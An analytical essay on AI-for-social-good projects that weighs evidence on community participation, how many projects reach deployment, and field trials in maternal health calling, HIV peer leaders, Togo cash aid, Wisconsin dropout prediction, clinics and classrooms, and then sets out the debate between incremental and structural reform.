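Two of the three prefer North to South, two prefer South to East, and two prefer East to North. Whichever food bank wins, a majority prefers another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

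Bondi and colleagues reply that imperfect methods can still work well in practice. They cite a food-rescue programme for which Kahng and colleagues collected people's preferences about where food should go, then used them to create "virtual voters" that could decide on later deliveries. This saves people from having to meet each time, but the virtual voters would also repeat any prejudice in the original answers.

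Sometimes the community and the researchers disagree. For example, villagers may consider elephant hunting acceptable while the team wants to prevent it. Bondi and colleagues advise finding out about such a disagreement early and ending the project if talks fail.

The hardest case is a majority that wants something unfair. Suppose most of a village wants a food-aid model to put recent migrants last. If the community alone defines social good, that model counts as social good. Under PACT it would not, because the migrants are part of the community and their basic needs have priority. That is the right answer, but it depends on a principle that the researchers brought, not one the village chose. As Berendt argued about the common good, a fair procedure needs some rules that the participants can't vote to remove.

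A veto could protect the migrants, and Bondi and colleagues want community representatives to be able to end a project. But powerful people can use a veto too. If tenant farmers want price forecasts to help them bargain with local traders, the traders are also affected and would want to stop the project. A narrower rule would let a group block a project that threatens its food, safety or health, but not one that only takes away a bargaining advantage. Somebody still has to decide which kind of loss a project would cause, and a village majority can't be the only judge when it stands to gain from the decision.

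## Do fair and trusted models improve people's lives?

A community can help design a project and still gain nothing from it, because nobody uses the model or because using it changes nothing. Finding out whether a project helped requires following it into the field and comparing the people it reached with similar people it didn't reach, but many projects stop long before then.

### How many projects reach use?

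Majumdar and colleagues begin their study by stating that the number of projects grew from 170 in 2018 to over 600 in 2023, and that 72% never leave research and development. Both figures come from a McKinsey report, *AI for social good* (Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues, 2024), but they have a different meaning there.

The 170 and the 600 are counts of "use cases", or types of problem that AI might help to solve, such as predicting which water pipes will leak. If a thousand cities each started a project on leaking pipes, McKinsey would still count one use case. The 72% is the share of about 60 surveyed experts who thought that most efforts so far had concentrated on research and innovation, not on adoption and scaling. It is the opinion of roughly 43 people about the whole field, not a failure rate for projects. Majumdar and colleagues also write that 55% of projects receive less than $250,000,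 but Bankhwal and colleagues were counting grants, mostly from American foundations, and one project can have several.

McKinsey's own figure for deployment looks much more encouraging, with at least one deployment for 492 of the 600 use cases (82%), but a single example anywhere in the world was enough to count. McKinsey's *From job placement to disaster relief* describes most of them as still in early pilot phases. In 2018 McKinsey found a deployment for about a third of its use cases, and many of those were small tests too. People are trying AI on a wider range of problems than before, but these figures don't measure how many attempts succeed.

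The interviews are better evidence. In 2025 Majumdar and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers, 21 of them in the United States, about 33 projects, and added five of their own. They list 23 of the 38 projects (61%) as deployed, far more than the two in 14 that Lin and colleagues found among partner organisations, or the 4.5% of papers on AI agents that report use in the field. Much of the gap probably arises because Majumdar and colleagues looked for experienced researchers who had had successful collaborations.

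They also use the label "deployed" generously. It covers an HIV-prevention project for which social work researchers supplied the labour and funding. It also covers a farming project that included locust forecasts, although elsewhere the article describes a locust-forecasting project that stalled after its first demonstration because an official, protective of their own expertise, doubted the model's value.

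### Why projects stall

University researchers need publications, and fieldwork produces few. One interviewee pointed out that a doctoral student may spend months on engineering while classmates publish three papers a year. Another had added unnecessary technical improvements to papers so that reviewers would accept the applied work. Staff at the partner organization have little reason to continue either, because the collaboration isn't part of their job and nobody pays them extra for it.

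The two sides may also want different things. In one conservation project, a senior official loved the idea of AI, but the rangers told the researchers they needed better shoes and guns. One team waited a year and a half for someone at a hospital who had stopped answering emails, although it had applied for a grant with a different hospital within three months. Another team spent months looking for data before discovering that its partner had never collected any. After a launch, the students who built the system graduate and the volunteers who learned to use it leave. A sophisticated system can also need software contracts worth millions of dollars.

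Very few of these obstacles concern the model's accuracy or fairness. A fairer patrol planner, for example, would not have solved the rangers' lack of shoes. These accounts come from the researchers, though, and people explaining why their own projects failed are more likely to mention legal delays than a bad idea. The researchers' most common advice was to deliver something small and useful first, such as a simple analysis that answers a question the partner already has.

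### Phone calls to mothers in India

SAHELI did reach regular use, and its designers have tested it in the field repeatedly. In April 2021 Mate and colleagues began a seven-week trial with 23,003 women in three groups. In the first group, the model chose whom ARMMAN's staff should phone. In the second, staff phoned women in turn, in the order they had enrolled. Staff did not phone the third group. They made about 225 calls a week to each of the first two groups, without knowing which group a woman belonged to.

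The researchers counted lost weeks of listening. A woman who was engaged at the start and stopped in week 5 had added three lost weeks by the end of week 7. Verma and colleagues give the results:

| Comparison | Reduction in lost weeks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Model against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Rota against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Model against rota | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The bottom row matters most for judging the model because it separates the benefit of choosing well whom to phone from the benefit of phoning anyone at all. Its p-value misses the 0.05 threshold, but Verma and colleagues count the result as significant at a looser threshold of 0.1.

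The percentages also make the gain sound larger than it was. The model's calls saved about 0.08 weeks of listening per woman in the group. Across about 7,670 women, that is some 630 weeks from about 1,575 calls, or 0.4 weeks per call, compared with about 0.07 weeks per call for the rota. If these estimates are right, calling a woman the model chose saved about six times as much listening as calling the next woman on the rota, but still less than half a week during the trial.

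*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes two follow-up studies, in January and May 2022, that did not repeat the result. They used models trained on different data, and the calls guided by those models did not prevent a significant number of lost weeks in either study. SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022, between the two.

The team also changed what it trained the model to do. The older version learned to predict women's behaviour as accurately as possible, and a separate step turned the predictions into a call list. The new version used *decision-focused learning*, which adjusts the model according to how much listening its call list would have produced in past data. Errors therefore count heavily for women near the cutoff for a call and not at all for women who would not be called either way. In a trial with 9,000 women, each version chose 300 women a week to call for six weeks.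 The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening. The older version reduced this loss by 181 weeks, or 10%, and the new one by 560, or nearly a third.

### From listening to health

More listening is only the first step in ARMMAN's theory of change. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the next step in *Beyond Listenership*, with 34,453 women who had enrolled in late 2023. They randomly assigned the women to either a group in which the model chose whom to phone or a group that got only the recorded messages. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to asked her 23 questions about health. The phoned women did 28% better on taking calcium after the birth (p = 0.041), 22% better on taking iron (p = 0.098), and 9% better on a question about the baby's weight at birth (p = 0.008).

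Dasgupta and colleagues present the gains in iron and calcium as statistically significant, but the iron result meets only the looser standard. With 23 questions, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05. A bigger worry is that the two groups were selected differently. The researchers surveyed only women who had answered the health worker's call in the phoned group, while in the other group they surveyed women whom the model would have chosen, including some who would never have answered.

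Suppose 60% of women answer such calls, and 50% of them take calcium, compared with 30% of those who don't answer. Suppose also that the calls have no effect. The survey would still show 50% of the phoned women taking calcium but only 42% of the comparison group (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30), an apparent improvement of 19%. The researchers matched women by the model's priority score, but this would not necessarily remove such a difference. The survey reduces it somewhat, because women who never pick up can't be surveyed in either group.

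Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* by including everyone the model had selected, whether or not they had answered. They saw encouraging signs but, according to the 2025 article, didn't establish a significant effect. Counting women who missed the call dilutes any real benefit, so the earlier method probably understates the calls' effect, and the later one may overstate it.

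The later trial also had no rota group, so even if the calcium result is right, it shows that a health worker's call can change what a mother does, not that the model chose better women to call. The evidence on the model's contribution comes from the listening trials and is mixed.

### Peer leaders and HIV

The researchers behind HEALER, the planner whose choices surprised shelter staff, also ran trials. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot with 62 homeless young people, 11 of whom an algorithm had picked to spread advice about HIV. After three months, the share who had taken an HIV test in the past six months had risen from 58% to 76%, while condom use stayed at about 65%. Only 38 of the 62 were still in the study by then, and those who stayed may also have been the most likely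 to get tested.

A much larger trial followed, with 713 young people at drop-in centres in a large American city. It had three groups: one with peer leaders chosen by an algorithm, one with the most popular young people as leaders, which is the standard method in public health, and one with no programme. Only the first group showed significant reductions in key risk behaviours, according to *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (2020). *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention* (2020) gives the share in each group who had anal sex without a condom:

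| Group | At the start | After 1 month | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders chosen by algorithm | 24.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Most popular as leaders | 38.5% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| No programme | 21.4% | 20.9% | 23.5% |

The pattern over time differed significantly between the groups, but by three months the rate had fallen by similar amounts, 10 percentage points with the algorithm's leaders and 9 with the popular leaders. The algorithm's group improved faster, and its rate fell by a larger share of its starting level (42% against 23%), but the groups' starting rates were so different that the groups are hard to compare. For vaginal sex without a condom, the researchers found no difference between the groups.

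The trial is good evidence that peer leaders can reduce risky behaviour, and moderate evidence that the algorithm chose them better than the standard method did. Unlike many projects, it measured behaviour that spreads HIV and tested the algorithm against what a health worker would otherwise have done. But the trial's success didn't make the help permanent. A researcher on the HIV work told Majumdar and colleagues that one partner would have loved to see an intervention continue but couldn't have provided it alone.

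### Cash in Togo and warnings in Wisconsin

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send money to poor people but had no complete register of who they were. Researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model left out 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9 to 35% more than a full register would have.

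Those figures describe only who would get the money. In a later randomised trial of the payments by the same researchers, recipients reported better food security, mental health and economic position. Phone data could help to tell poorer people from richer ones, but when the researchers used phone records and a model to measure these improvements, the method failed to detect them.

Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils won't graduate is the clearest case of an accurate model with little demonstrated benefit. The state gives schools a risk score for each pupil. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of data and found that the scores ranked pupils accurately. To measure the system's effect, they compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for a "high risk" label. These pupils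 are nearly alike apart from the label, so a gap in their later graduation rates would suggest that the label had made a difference. The system may have raised graduation by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

Labelling pupils as at risk doesn't give them help such as a tutor or a bus to school. Perdomo and colleagues also argued that the state could target help just as efficiently by school and district, because a pupil's surroundings account for so much of the risk. The scores were accurate but not fair. The Markup, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that false alarms were far more common for Black pupils than for white ones.

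A little arithmetic connects these cases. The gain from choosing people with a model, compared with some simpler method, is

number of people helped × (average effect on those the model picks − average effect on those the simpler method picks).

In the 2021 ARMMAN trial this was about 1,575 × (0.40 − 0.07), or 520 weeks of listening. In Wisconsin both effects may have been close to zero. If so, even a perfect prediction of who would drop out would have helped little or not at all.

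### Language models in clinics and classrooms

Recent trials test language models that give advice themselves instead of choosing who gets help from a person. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an assistant that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compares 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

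Every clinician who had the assistant and answered a survey said that it had improved the care they gave, but patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better afterwards. The assistant may still have helped some of them. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large trial can miss a benefit to the few for whom a mistake would have been serious. So far, the trial supports the claim that the assistant reduces errors, but not that it makes patients healthier.

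*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria of after-school English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot. After six weeks, pupils in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The trial measured learning directly, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra hours of lessons with a teacher present, because the comparison group got neither.

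Newer models have long since surpassed the ones used in both trials. A better model might improve the advice, but it wouldn't increase a clinic's supply of medicine or a school's supply of electricity.

### Four different findings

Accuracy, fairness, use and benefit each need separate evidence. For each of the four, at least one project covered so far had it but lacked another that people might have expected to come with it.

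| What held | The case | What did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An American hospital algorithm predicted patients' spending well | Fairness: it passed over sicker Black patients |
| Fairness | A correction brought recall for different groups closer together in Kansas jail records | Benefit: past records can't show whether anyone's health would improve |
| Use | ARMMAN was using SAHELI every week by May 2022 | Benefit: a study that month found no significant gain in listening |
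| Benefit | The HIV trial reduced risky behaviour | Lasting use: the researchers had supplied the staff and funding |

The Nairobi clinicians' trust in their assistant is a good reason to expect them to keep using it, but it is weak evidence about whether patients recover.

The four findings are still connected, since a model that misses most of the people in need probably won't help many. But a charity that spends its whole budget establishing the first two may have no money left to look for the fourth, which was the purpose of the project.

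### Does the field have a theory of change?

In *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), Green also argues that data scientists rarely ask what kind of social change their tools produce. He writes that they see a problem such as crime or poverty, build a tool that slightly improves the existing response, and assume that enough small improvements will add up to a better society.

Green compares this to a *greedy algorithm*, a method that always takes the step that brings the biggest immediate improvement. A walker in fog who only ever steps uphill may end up on top of a small hill beside a mountain, because reaching the mountain would require going down first. Green points out that data scientists know greedy methods fail on complicated problems, yet take the same approach to politics.

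Green borrows the philosopher André Gorz's distinction between *reformist* reforms, which aim to make an existing system work better, and *non-reformist* reforms, which start from what people need and work toward it. Either kind can be small. In American courts, replacing cash bail with a risk score is reformist, because the courts still jail people before trial and only change how they choose them. Ending cash bail and pretrial detention would be non-reformist. Green worries that risk scores make this harder to achieve by making detention look scientific and letting officials take credit for reform. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted risk scores, decided that they could no longer be part of its solution.

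The bail example is strong because the two reforms compete directly. The argument is harder to extend to projects that don't block other reforms. For example, nobody has shown that a better call list at ARMMAN made India less likely to train more midwives. Green doesn't rule out that data science can improve society, but he wants people to compare it with other possible reforms as well as with leaving things as they are. The 2019 NeurIPS workshop where he presented the argument also held a panel on competing theories of change, *Towards a Social Good?*, so some people in the field had recognised the gap.

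### The case for small steps

Niskanen Center's *The case for incremental change with Greg Berman and Aubrey Fox* argues for gradual reform in general and doesn't discuss AI. Berman and Fox's examples include Social Security, the American public pension, which started cautiously in the 1930s. The slow start let its designers notice and correct mistakes, and the pension later became the government's most popular programme. Berman and Fox also credit many small changes for the fall in New York's crime between 1990 and 2009, when homicides dropped by 82%.

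The New York figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since crime fell in much of the country over the same years. Social Security is a better example, but it partly supports Green's side. It began modestly, yet it created a new public institution, which looks more like a small step toward a different system than an improvement to the existing one.

A better argument for small steps is that people can test them. Wisconsin's scores had a clear cutoff and affected one part of school life, so researchers could estimate their effect. Nobody can run the same test on a redesign of the whole school system. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019), an early report on the field, recommended starting many small prototypes while warning against short-lived "feel-good" stories. This advice is sensible if somebody measures the results and stops the prototypes that don't work.

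Shi and colleagues add that a project can succeed without staying in use if it changes how people deal with the problem. But they also ask whether a social care provider would do more good with a better way of turning data into decisions or with a grant to hire five more social workers.

### Four roles for computing

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this criticism and suggest four roles that computer scientists' work can play in supporting larger reforms.

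As a *diagnostic*, computing is used to measure a problem, not to solve it. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their test of face software, Microsoft and IBM reported better accuracy, and later research and campaigning led some governments to restrict face recognition. Abebe and colleagues warn that people start to aim for a measure once it matters to them. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of another's rate, American regulators treat that as strong evidence of discrimination, and some employers now aim for that number and overlook other kinds of bias. Diagnosing a problem also doesn't ensure that it gets solved. Homelessness, for example, persists even though it is well known to be widespread.

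Computing acts as a *formalizer* when it requires people to state exactly what they want. A law can tell judges to consider "risk", but a programmer has to choose a specific outcome to predict. Some bail tools predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, although the law is concerned with people who flee or commit violence. Defendants often miss hearings because they lack transport or are confused about the date. When the definition is written down, campaigners can challenge it directly.

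The third role is *rebuttal*, showing what technology can't do, as in the proofs that a risk score can't meet several definitions of fairness at once. The fourth is *synecdoche*, in which a part stands for the whole. A dispute over one computer program can make the public notice an old injustice, as the argument about COMPAS drew attention to how American courts treat Black defendants.

None of the four roles requires the model to improve anyone's life directly, so they are easier to fulfil than the promises of most social-good projects. But other people still have to make the larger change, and if no one acts on a diagnosis, it is no more useful than an undeployed model.

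### Which side do the trials support?

The HIV trial is the best evidence that small technical improvements can help people. It kept the existing programme and changed only who led it, and the leaders chosen by the algorithm seem to have done better than those chosen the usual way. The young people were still homeless afterwards, as Green could point out, but they had a lower risk of a serious disease, and nothing suggests that the trial delayed anyone's housing.

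ARMMAN's trials also support the incremental case, but more weakly. The improvement was small and didn't appear every time, though directing calls that staff would make anyway is unlikely to entrench a harmful institution. The trials in Nairobi and Nigeria fit the incremental case too, but the Nairobi trial hasn't yet shown that patients are healthier, and the Nigerian trial tested extra lessons along with the software.

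The Togo case partly supports both sides. The benefit came from the cash, and giving people cash was a political choice. But without a model, the government would have had to choose recipients more crudely, because a full register would have come too late. Paying everyone would have required no model and excluded no poor person, but each poor person would have received less from the same budget.

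The Wisconsin case supports Green's argument. The state could accurately predict which children would struggle, but there was no clear evidence that the predictions helped them, and much of the risk lay in conditions that a score can't change. The case also shows the diagnostic role that Abebe and colleagues describe at its most useful, because the same data showed which schools and districts needed help. Abebe was one of the researchers on the Wisconsin study.

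None of these trials resolves Shi and colleagues' question about the five social workers. ARMMAN's rota group received as many calls as the model's group, so the comparison left out the cost of building the model. A harder test would use the model for one group and, for another, spend the same money on extra health workers, who could phone more women from a simple list.
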